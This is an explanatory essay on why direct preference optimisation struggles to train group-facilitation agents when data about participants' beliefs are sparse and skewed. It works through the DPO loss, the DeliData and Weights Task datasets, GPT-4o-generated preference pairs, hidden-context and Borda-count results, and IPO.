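# Limits of direct preference optimisation when data about user beliefs are sparse and skewed

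## What is direct preference optimisation, and why would a collaborator need to know what people believe?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of training a language model on comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then raises the model's probability of giving the better answer relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. They tried DPO on continuing film reviews, summarising forum posts and answering a single user.

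Group problem-solving is a harder setting because the model has to prompt people to think again. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Colorado State University, argues that DPO struggles there because explicit signals of what people believe are "sparse and skewed". Judging that claim requires some understanding of what makes a remark useful to a group and what DPO does with its data.

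### A disagreement over four cards

In the Wason card selection task, a puzzle from the psychology of reasoning, four cards show D, A, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The players must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 or the D could break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number and any number behind a consonant.

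Most people choose the vowel and the even number, the two kinds of card that the rule mentions. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) calls this answer the Lure. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021), in *DeliData*, attribute it to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that would support a claim instead of evidence that would refute it. They had people answer alone, discuss the cards in a group chat for a suggested five to seven minutes, and then answer again. In 43.8% of the groups that ended with a correct answer, no member had started with one, so discussion can help people find the correct answer.

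Now take an invented exchange. Ana writes that she would turn only A. Ben writes that he would turn the 4. Neither says why.

Ben may be reading the rule backwards, as if an even number had to have a vowel behind it. A good reply would then ask whether the rule requires anything to be behind an even number. Or he may understand the rule and want to see a vowel behind the 4 because it would support the rule. The better question then is what he could find there that would prove the rule false. He may also take the A for granted and mean "the 4 as well". Ana may think that a rule about vowels concerns only the vowels she can see, and someone should ask her whether another card might have a vowel on its back. If instead she thinks she is allowed only one card, she just needs the instructions repeated.

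A reply that suits one of these beliefs can do harm under another. Asking whether a consonant behind the 4 would break the rule helps Ben if he has read the rule backwards. It also confirms Ana's correct decision to leave the 4 alone, and if the group then settles on her answer, it still misses the 7. (Karadzhov and colleagues' finer scoring gives a quarter of a point for each card handled correctly, so choosing only the A earns 0.75 and choosing only the 4 earns 0.25.) The open disagreement is about the 4, but Ana's only mistake is leaving out the 7, which Ben has also left out.

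Recording people's choices as they talk only partly reveals what they believe. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes a tracker in the DeliData corpus that approximates each participant's current selection after every message. But the log shows Ben's choice of 4 in the same way whichever belief led him to it.

### From preference pairs to a loss

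DPO starts from preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt $x$, which in a group setting is the conversation so far. The judge preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed collection of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$. The source of the answers, human or machine, is called the sampling distribution. In the standard recipe, it is the language model itself after ordinary fine-tuning on good examples.

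The next ingredient is a theory of how preferences arise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

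Here $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ given $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a score for $y_1$ that is 2 higher gives about 88%. The whole method depends on the fact that adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

RLHF fits a reward function $r$ to the pairs and then looks for a language model that earns high reward without drifting too far from where it began:

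$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The trained model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts from the data and answers drawn from the model. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the trained model, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised.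 Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward function is accurate only near the answers it learned from, and because without it the model may produce only a few high-scoring replies.

This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and flip its sign, and for each prompt the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over answers drawn from a candidate model $\pi$. Then define

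$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best model: the reference model with each answer weighted up or down according to its reward. A small $\beta$ makes the reweighting fierce. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5, the best model favours the better one by about 148 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, and by only 1.65 to 1 at $\beta = 1$.

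The formula is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Put the trainable $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and what is left of an answer's reward is its implicit reward:

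$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Ask $\pi_\theta$ to make the $N$ recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The implicit reward explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL penalty is still present implicitly, through the reference model in each reward.

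### One pair, worked through

Suppose Ben has just asked for the 4 and the dataset holds two replies. The judge preferred a question, "What could be behind the 4 that would break the rule?", to a reply that announces the solution. The log-probabilities below are invented, and the calculation uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code.

| Reply | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
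|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: the question about the 4 | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected: the announced solution | −41 | −38 | −3 | −0.3 |

The preferred reply's implicit reward is higher by 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the trained model implies a 62% chance that a judge would prefer the question, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. Before training, the two models were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Training has therefore reduced the loss. If the two implicit rewards had been swapped, the loss would have been 0.974.

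Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrong the current ranking is. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 for the pair in the table and 0.622 if the order were reversed. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the replies' log-probabilities, so values of −50 and −51 under the trained model would produce the same 0.474, even though the good question would then be less likely than before training.

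Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best model. Every family of such functions contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. The theorem is about what the formula can express, and it doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs from particular conversations will lead to the right member.

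The choice of reference model also depends on where the data came from. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that wrote the answers when it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the preferred answers alone and use that, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the unknown source of the answers.

### How PPO differs

The usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It needs a separate reward model, which developers train on the same kind of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then repeatedly writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, and the language model shifts towards the answers that scored well. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that developers also have to train a value function, which estimates how much reward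 to expect, and that a poorly trained reward model can badly affect the result. DPO needs no separate reward model, value function or fresh answers, because it learns only from recorded answers. PPO can learn from what the model currently writes, but it relies on the reward model's scores for answers that no judge has compared.

### Common ground and friction

The DPO loss contains no term for what anyone believes. Beliefs can affect the loss only through the conversation text in $x$ and the judge's choice between replies. Nath and colleagues wanted to train a model whose purpose centres on beliefs, and needed vocabulary to describe it.

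Common ground, which Nath and colleagues take from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, is the set of beliefs that members of a conversation share. A frictive state arises when members hold contradictory beliefs about something the task depends on, with one believing a proposition and another seeing evidence against it. Some of these contradictions are harmless because the group can finish the task without settling them. Nath and colleagues call a frictive state functional when it blocks progress or puts the task at serious risk.

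A friction intervention is an utterance that prompts the group to re-examine its beliefs in the light of the evidence without giving the answer. It need not take sides. The question in the worked example is a friction intervention, unlike the announced solution. Karadzhov and colleagues describe a similar idea, probing, which provokes discussion without adding new information, as in "Why did you think it wasn't 8?" The model that learns to make these interventions is the intervention agent, and its collaborators are the people it talks to, or the models playing them. Timing matters as well as wording. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration, and that misleading friction could derail it.

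The definition of a frictive state fits the quarrel over the 4 well enough but fits the missing 7 badly, because Ana and Ben do not contradict each other if they both assume that the 7 is irrelevant. Their false belief is then part of their common ground, and an agent that looked only for contradictions would miss it. Nath and colleagues describe interventions more broadly than frictive states, and include prompting people to question mistaken assumptions they take for granted in a dialogue, but the agent still has to infer that the assumption is there.

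### The Weights Task

Nath and colleagues' other test bed is the Weights Task, a physical task in which three people use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. They learn at the start that the red block weighs 10 grams. They have to find the weights of the other four (blue 10 grams, green 20, purple 30 and yellow 50) and the pattern behind them, which is that from the green block on, each weight is the sum of the two before it. Nath and colleagues generated their training data with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their instructions to the model allow only two blocks on the scale at a time. But a sample exchange in the same instructions uses three, balancing the green and red blocks together against the purple.

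Evidence here comes from the scale as well as from argument, and people often discuss it in fragments. In one transcript, a group has weighed several blocks and a participant supposes that they all go up in tens. GPT-4o's preferred intervention asks whether to double-check that assumption, since the purple block may not fit. The lower-ranked one suggests that the increments might be random, "like 10, 15, or 25 grams". Both question the same belief, which is true. Nath and colleagues read the first as sending the group back to the scale and the second as inviting it to give up structured reasoning. A training method has to learn that distinction from two similar sentences and a transcript that is mostly fragmentary talk about blocks.

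### Too few signals, and an unrepresentative set of them

"Sparse and skewed" runs together two complaints that call for different evidence and perhaps different cures.

Sparsity is a shortage of evidence about beliefs. Ben asks for the 4 without giving a reason, so the model can receive the same $x$ from two conversations that call for different replies. More conversations like this would not help much, because they would leave out the same information. Longer explanations from the players might help, as might a separate description of what each player thinks.

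Skew concerns which situations get into $\mathcal{D}$, and how often. The loss is an average over the recorded pairs, so a situation that fills most of the dataset has most of the influence, even if it is rare in use. If nearly all the recorded groups had wrongly chosen the 4, a model could become very good at asking about the 4 but be little help to a group that had overlooked the 7. Human records are also biased towards conflicts that are easy to notice because, as Nath and colleagues point out, participants may fail to intervene when they have not noticed a frictive state or do not think it matters.

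Compensating for sparse data can increase the skew. Having GPT-4o write thousands of interventions makes up for the few that people produced, but those interventions reflect GPT-4o's own tendencies, and Nath and colleagues acknowledge that such models are prone to biases towards length and certain styles of language.

Neither complaint is specific to DPO. A reward model for PPO is trained on the same pairs and the same transcripts, which leave people's beliefs unstated, and Nath and colleagues themselves also criticise several of DPO's rivals for depending on the data. To make a case against DPO in particular, a critic would have to show that its loss handles such data worse than the alternatives do.

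## How much do recorded collaborations reveal about beliefs?

The claim that evidence of belief is sparse and skewed rests on two collections of recorded conversations, DeliData for the card puzzle and the Weights Task Dataset for the block task. The two datasets are sparse in different ways.

### What the two datasets hold

DeliData contains 500 group chats. Nath and colleagues offer it as an example of sparsity, reporting 17,110 utterances and an average of 3.46 probing utterances per group, in which someone prompts the others to think or talk. That is about 1,730 probes, or one utterance in ten, which is not especially rare. The variety of the probes is a bigger problem than their number.

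Karadzhov and colleagues label 1,739 utterances in their corpus as probing. In 785 of these, the speaker is only managing the conversation ("Let's discuss our initial solutions"), and in 490 the speaker asks about the answer itself ("Are we going for A and 4?"). In the remaining 464, fewer than one per group, the speaker asks for reasoning, and only this kind of question is likely to show why Ben wants the 4.

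Open conflict is even rarer. The same labels mark 2,048 expressions of agreement, 111 of disagreement and 45 suggestions of an opposite solution. The figure of 111 is probably too low, because the scheme labels an objection that comes with a reason as reasoning. Still, people had many wrong answers to object to, since only about 11% of the answers they gave alone were correct. A model trained on these chats would get many examples of people agreeing but few of anyone handling a disagreement.

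Later papers describe the corpus inconsistently. Nath and colleagues describe groups of five, but Karadzhov and colleagues report a mean of 3.16 participants per group, and *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), a later paper from DeliData's creators, gives a range of two to five. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* reports 1,974 participants, whereas Karadzhov and colleagues report 1,579. The smaller count probably leaves out participants who never posted a message, since about a fifth of participants never did and the difference is 20% of the larger figure.

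Probing is fairly common whether the number of utterances is taken as 14,003 or 17,110. Karadzhov and colleagues give the lower count, which would make probing one utterance in eight. The higher count may include some of the card clicks and submitted answers that DeliData's transcripts also log.

The Weights Task Dataset is sparse, with almost three hours of video of ten groups of three people. Average dialogue lengths in *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* (Nath, Venkatesha and colleagues, 2024) imply about 2,400 utterances. Nath and colleagues' annotators found about four friction interventions per group, so roughly 40 in total, or one in every 60 utterances. The count depends on the definition, however. *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* lists 194 probing utterances in the same ten groups, where probing means explicitly asking others for input.

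The outcomes of the conversations are also skewed. All ten groups found the correct weights, according to *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (2024), so the dataset has no example of a group that stayed wrong. In DeliData, by contrast, about two-thirds of the final answers were wrong.

### Why silence is not a label

People may fail to intervene in a conversation when an intervention is needed, because they have missed a conflict or think it harmless. An agent trained to copy their silence would learn to overlook the same conflicts. Ana and Ben never mention the 7, and their chat would read the same if both had considered the 7 and wrongly ruled it out.

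Silent participants cause a similar difficulty. DeliData's tracker keeps a person's last recorded selection until they change it, whether or not they are still paying attention. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* compares two ways of treating silent members in 100 of the groups. The share of groups that ended in full agreement is 24.0% if silent members are assumed to still hold their last recorded choice, and 57.0% if only people who posted a message are counted.

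Recorded conversations also lack the preference pairs that DPO needs. A transcript contains only the reply that somebody made, so even a well-chosen human probe comes with no rejected alternative.

### How GPT-4o filled the gap

Nath and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o produce the pairs. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), a follow-up study that tests trained agents in simulated conversations, gives the most detailed description of the procedure for DeliData. The team started with 400 dialogues from the corpus and used GPT-4o both as an intervention agent and as a collaborator playing every participant.

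At each turn, the intervention agent described the current frictive state and wrote several candidate interventions. The collaborator replied to each candidate and scored it from 1 to 10 for its effect on the group's progress. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates formed a pair, with the highest as the preferred intervention and the lowest as the rejected one. The preferred intervention and the reply to it were added to the conversation before the next turn. Fifteen turns in each of 400 dialogues gave 6,000 pairs.

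The earlier paper instead describes GPT-4o receiving sequences of 15 utterances from the DeliData dialogues and 10 from the Weights Task dialogues, labelling the frictive states and generating scored interventions. Both papers report the same final number of DeliData pairs and the same mean scores, so they probably describe the same data. The difference matters because, if the conversations were roleplays, GPT-4o wrote much of what the participants appear to believe.

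The final number is 68,618 pairs, and most of the increase comes from swapping cards. A program replaced vowels with other vowels, even numbers with other even numbers and odd numbers with other odd numbers throughout the conversation, the description of the frictive state and both interventions. For example, an exchange about Ben's 4 might become the same exchange about an 8. The program also swapped consonants according to the earlier paper, but not according to the later one.

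Swapping makes it harder for a model to do well by memorising that good replies mention a 7. It also teaches the model that all even numbers play the same part in the puzzle. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* adds the practical reason that a model with 8 billion parameters would overfit a smaller dataset.

But swapping cannot add a new misunderstanding, a new way of expressing doubt or a new kind of group. If nobody in the 6,000 original pairs overlooks the odd number, nobody in the 68,618 will either. Because every pair gets about 11 versions, each kind of conflict also keeps roughly the same weight in DPO's loss. The original 6,000 is a better estimate of how many belief conflicts the data cover, but it is still too high because the pairs come from only 400 starting points.

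The Weights Task data covered only ten groups, too few for the same approach, so Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o generate conversations instead. The simulated participants had personalities that combined different facets of the Big Five traits, a standard scheme in psychology. GPT-4o also wrote and scored six interventions for each frictive state. Nath and colleagues made a smaller set of pairs from the ten human conversations and kept it for testing.

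| Preference data | Source of the conversations | Pairs | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliData | Human dialogues, continued by GPT-4o in the later account | 68,618 (6,000 before swapping) | 8.03 | 3.96 |
| Simulated Weights Task | GPT-4o | 56,698 | 8.48 | 6.01 |
| Original Weights Task | Ten human groups | 4,299 | 8.36 | 6.35 |

The DeliData means were calculated before the swapping. On average, the scores of the two replies differ by about 4 points in a DeliData pair and about 2.5 in a simulated Weights Task pair. DPO discards this information because its loss depends only on which reply ranks higher. A rejected intervention that scored 6 out of 10 may have been serviceable, but training treats it the same as one that scored 2.

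### What the human check covered

To find out whether people shared GPT-4o's preferences, Nath and colleagues took 50 pairs from each task and asked two annotators which intervention would better prompt the group to reflect without giving away the solution. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for DeliData and 0.58 for the Weights Task. A kappa of 0 means raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. If the annotators chose each option equally often, these values correspond to agreement on about 48 of the 50 pairs for DeliData and 40 of the 50 for the Weights Task. The lower figure fits the narrower gap in scores, since close pairs should be harder to rank.

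Nath and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's preferences match human judgement, but *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* describes the same kappa figures as agreement between the two annotators, both male undergraduates. On that reading, kappa alone does not establish the conclusion, because two people can agree with each other and still disagree with GPT-4o. The share of pairs in which each annotator chose the option GPT-4o preferred would be a simpler and more useful measure.

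The annotators also saw each pair only after GPT-4o had identified the conflict and written both replies. If it had missed that Ana and Ben were both ignoring the 7, neither reply would have mentioned the 7, and the annotators could still have agreed completely on which of two questions about the 4 was better. The thousands of new examples therefore cover the conflicts GPT-4o identifies and favour the remedies it rates highly.

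### Simulated people may agree too easily

GPT-4o also simulated the people, and there is some evidence that language models simulate groups poorly. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* gave each simulated participant the answer that a real DeliData participant had chosen before the discussion, then let the group talk. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85.2% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% of the time in its reasoning mode. In the simulations, 0.2% of participants stayed silent, compared with 20.1% of the people.

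The simulated participants also gave up their assigned beliefs readily. In chat mode, 34.6% kept theirs for the whole discussion, and in reasoning mode only 17.1% did. Training data made this way would contain too few participants who, like a stubborn Ben, hear a good question and still want the 4. An intervention might then score highly because the simulated group was about to agree anyway.

The study did not use GPT-4o. A second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed too much, so the problem seems less specific to DeepSeek. But in a small exploratory test on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with five groups and no correct answer, the simulated participants changed their opinions less readily than people did. I therefore expect GPT-4o's card-puzzle groups to agree too much, but I don't know by how much, and the same may not be true for other tasks.

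### Can anyone recover beliefs from dialogue?

Another way to handle sparse evidence is to extract more from what people did say, since the evidence for a belief is often scattered. *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* used GPT-3.5 to pick out the earlier utterances that had led to each probing question, and in DeliData the model found about two per question. People who checked a sample of 25 largely agreed that the chosen utterances had prompted the question. They agreed less about the model's explanations of why, which are where a belief would have to be mentioned.

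Obiso, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue*, tried to track beliefs with arithmetic. They define epistemic friction as resistance to taking in new information, and represent a person's beliefs about the five blocks as a list of five numbers, $b$. Each remark by someone else is another such list, $u$. In slightly altered notation, the update is

$$b' = b + \min(c,\ a s)\,\cos(b,u)\,u$$

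where $\cos(b,u)$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is positive when they point the same way and negative when they conflict, and $s$ is its sign. The constant $a$ sets the force of a remark, and $c$ caps how far agreement can strengthen a belief.

Suppose a participant believes that the red and blue blocks weigh 10 grams each, so $b = [10, 10, 0, 0, 0]$, and someone suggests that the blue one does not, so $u = [0, -10, 0, 0, 0]$. The cosine between $b$ and $u$ is −0.707. With $a = c = 1$, the new list is $[10, 2.93, 0, 0, 0]$. The 2.93 means that the participant is less committed to the blue block's weight, not that they now think it weighs 2.93 grams.

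Obiso and colleagues tested this on the four Weights Task groups with full annotations of speech and expressed beliefs. In each group they followed the person who spoke least, updating that person's list after every relevant remark. They then predicted weights from each group's final list, using a regression fitted to the other three groups. The typical error was 2.2 to 2.9 grams in three groups and 7.7 grams in the other, whose dialogue was shorter and sparser. The error was usually largest for the yellow block, probably because groups reached it last and said less about it.

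The test is weak, even though these errors look small. Every group finished with the same correct weights, so a program that ignored the conversation and always predicted 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 would have made no error. Obiso and colleagues also chose $a$ and $c$ using the same four groups, and did not compare their method with any other. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the method could tell Ana's beliefs from Ben's.

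In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which participants know different things. Three "directors" each see one side of a Lego structure, and a "builder" has to build it from their instructions. Only the builder may touch the blocks. The researchers annotated speech, gestures and actions in ten groups. Two annotators also recorded which statements each participant accepted, doubted or rejected. Their agreement (kappa = 0.81) shows that people with access to the video can agree fairly well about the beliefs that others express.

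Zhu and colleagues then compared language models with simple rules, which assume that people believe what they see, do and say. Under these rules, a belief is shared once at least two people accept it. The models were Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 billion, and GPT-5-mini, which was replaced by GPT-5 when it left out answers. Zhu and colleagues scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

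Given all the annotations, Qwen predicted the finished structure best, with a mean score of 0.67 over the nine groups that succeeded. The rules scored 0.37 and the GPT-5 models 0.25. When the models listed the group's shared beliefs, their final lists overlapped little with those from the rules, with mean scores between 0.14 and 0.36. The low overlap does not show which lists were wrong, because the rules are only a rough guide to beliefs, as people sometimes say things to try them out. Two of the models were very small, so the scores are weak evidence of what larger or newer ones could do.

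Qwen and the GPT-5 models matched the rules perfectly on the tenth group, which never built the right structure. The participants were so confused that they shared few beliefs, and the models returned small or empty lists. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can detect missing common ground. However, this is only one group, and a model that returned an empty list by default would do well on it too. An intervention agent would also have to work out which belief was in dispute before it could ask a useful question.

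## Why do sparse and skewed preferences hurt DPO?

Suppose a judge compares the same two replies in 100 group conversations about the cards. One reply encourages the group to carry on, and the other asks why its members made their choices. In 95 conversations the members agree, and the judge prefers "carry on". In the other five their beliefs conflict, and the judge, who has read their private answers, prefers "ask why". These invented numbers help separate the harm DPO causes from the harm any method would cause with the same comparisons.

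### One hundred comparisons, with and without the conflict in the transcript

If the transcripts give no hint of the conflict, the model receives what is in effect the same prompt $x$ every time. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of "carry on" minus that of "ask why". The DPO loss, averaged over the 100 comparisons, is then

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -0.95\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.05\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.95$, which means $m = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$. At that point, each of the 95 majority pairs has a weight of 0.05 in training and each of the other five has a weight of 0.95. Both groups therefore have a total weight of 4.75, and their opposing effects on $m$ cancel. The fitted preference for carrying on is 95% in every conversation, including the five where it is the wrong reply.

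The trained model's behaviour is far more lopsided than 95 to 5. Implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a reply's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, so the two replies' log-ratios differ by $\ln 19/\beta$, or 29.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model gave the replies equal probability, the trained model would favour "carry on" by about 6 trillion to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the odds would be 19 to 1. Another 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions would not change the odds in either case.

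A separate reward model fitted to the same labels would also give the two replies rewards that differ by 2.94, and the best language model for that reward has the same odds of producing one reply over the other. PPO would therefore be optimising towards the same result as DPO. Switching algorithms would not remove the harm, because it comes from skewed data combined with missing context.

Now suppose the transcripts do show the conflict, because Ben argues for the 4 and Ana objects. The model then gets two different prompts and can learn a different preference for each. For the five conflicted groups, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m')$, where $m'$ is the margin in favour of "ask why". The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it keeps falling however large the margin gets. With enough training, then, the model would ask why every time, based on only five labels.

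The 95 labels from the agreeing groups are also unanimous, but they are much stronger evidence. If judges preferred "ask why" only 80% of the time, five comparisons would still all favour it about one time in three, while 95 would all favour it less than once in a billion times. Small sets of labels are therefore often unanimous by chance, but the DPO loss increases the margin without limit in both cases, pushing the model towards certainty.

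Skew can still hurt DPO when the conflict is visible, because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse a single training step in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The change in an answer's implicit reward is proportional both to how far the model underrates the answer and to how often the answer appears in the data. At the start of training, the push towards "carry on" in agreeing groups is therefore 19 times as strong as the push towards "ask why" in conflicted ones. Until the network can distinguish the two kinds of transcript, some of the stronger push will carry over to the conflicted groups. A reward model trained by the same kind of steps would have the same problem.

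### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a judge's preference but is missing from the learner's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the students who need the money. The hidden context is the user's income in this example, and what Ana and Ben believe in the card conversations.

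Their main theorem identifies what a learner does with such data. Define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that it wins a comparison against the available answers:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and $p(a \succ b)$ averages over the hidden context. The name comes from a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry learner ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward function that can take any value, so more data and a bigger model would not stop the learner from ranking answers this way.

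Borda counts record how often an answer wins but not by how much. Suppose an unnecessary question sets an agreeing group back by one unit of progress. Asking why in every conversation is then better on average if a conflicted group gains more than 19 units from it, but the Borda count favours carrying on however large the gain. A group that would otherwise submit the wrong cards might well gain more than 19 units.

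Training on the size of each preference would help in principle, because least-squares regression on those sizes recovers the average benefit. But GPT-4o's scores for interventions would not be enough here. They are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the largest gap between two scores is only nine times the smallest nonzero gap, and five strong preferences could never outweigh 95 weak ones.

The theorem covers the reward models used in RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives the corresponding result for DPO. With unlimited data, ranking answers by the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. This Borda count averages an answer's win rate over alternatives drawn from the sampling distribution, so the choice of alternatives can change which answer ranks first.

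Suppose a third reply announces the solution. Judges prefer "ask why" to "carry on" in 45% of comparisons and to the third reply in 95%, and they prefer "carry on" to the third reply in 60%. If the three replies are equally common in the sample, "ask why" comes first, with a count of 0.63 against 0.55 for "carry on". If only 5% of sampled replies announce the solution and the other two are equally common, "carry on" comes first, by 0.53 to 0.50, even though the judges' preferences are the same. When GPT-4o writes all the candidates, the kinds of reply it tends to write can therefore influence which intervention wins, in addition to any bias in its scores.

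A learner may not be able to recover the missing context from the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues in which choices between two answers are not always enough to separate groups with different preferences. For example, the same labels, split 95 to 5, could come from five groups with a hidden conflict or from 100 identical groups and a judge who errs once in 20 comparisons. The suggested remedy is richer feedback, such as comparisons among three answers. A related approach infers hidden types of user and trains a separate policy for each.

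Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. On a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, this method detected the conflict between the two aims. An intervention agent might ask a question when the spread is wide, although the spread alone would not identify which belief to ask about.

### Unanimous labels and IPO

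The runaway margin in the five conflicted groups is an example of a problem described in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). If one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can only fit the data by making the gap between their rewards infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty stops working.

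This applies directly to the friction data. GPT-4o's scores put each pair in one order, so every recorded preference is unanimous.

There is some reason to single out DPO here. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the separate reward model in RLHF usually underfits such labels, partly because developers regularise it. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect during reinforcement learning. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the best-fitting reward is finite. RLHF's advantage therefore depends on imperfect reward training, and developers can get some of the same benefit in DPO by stopping early.

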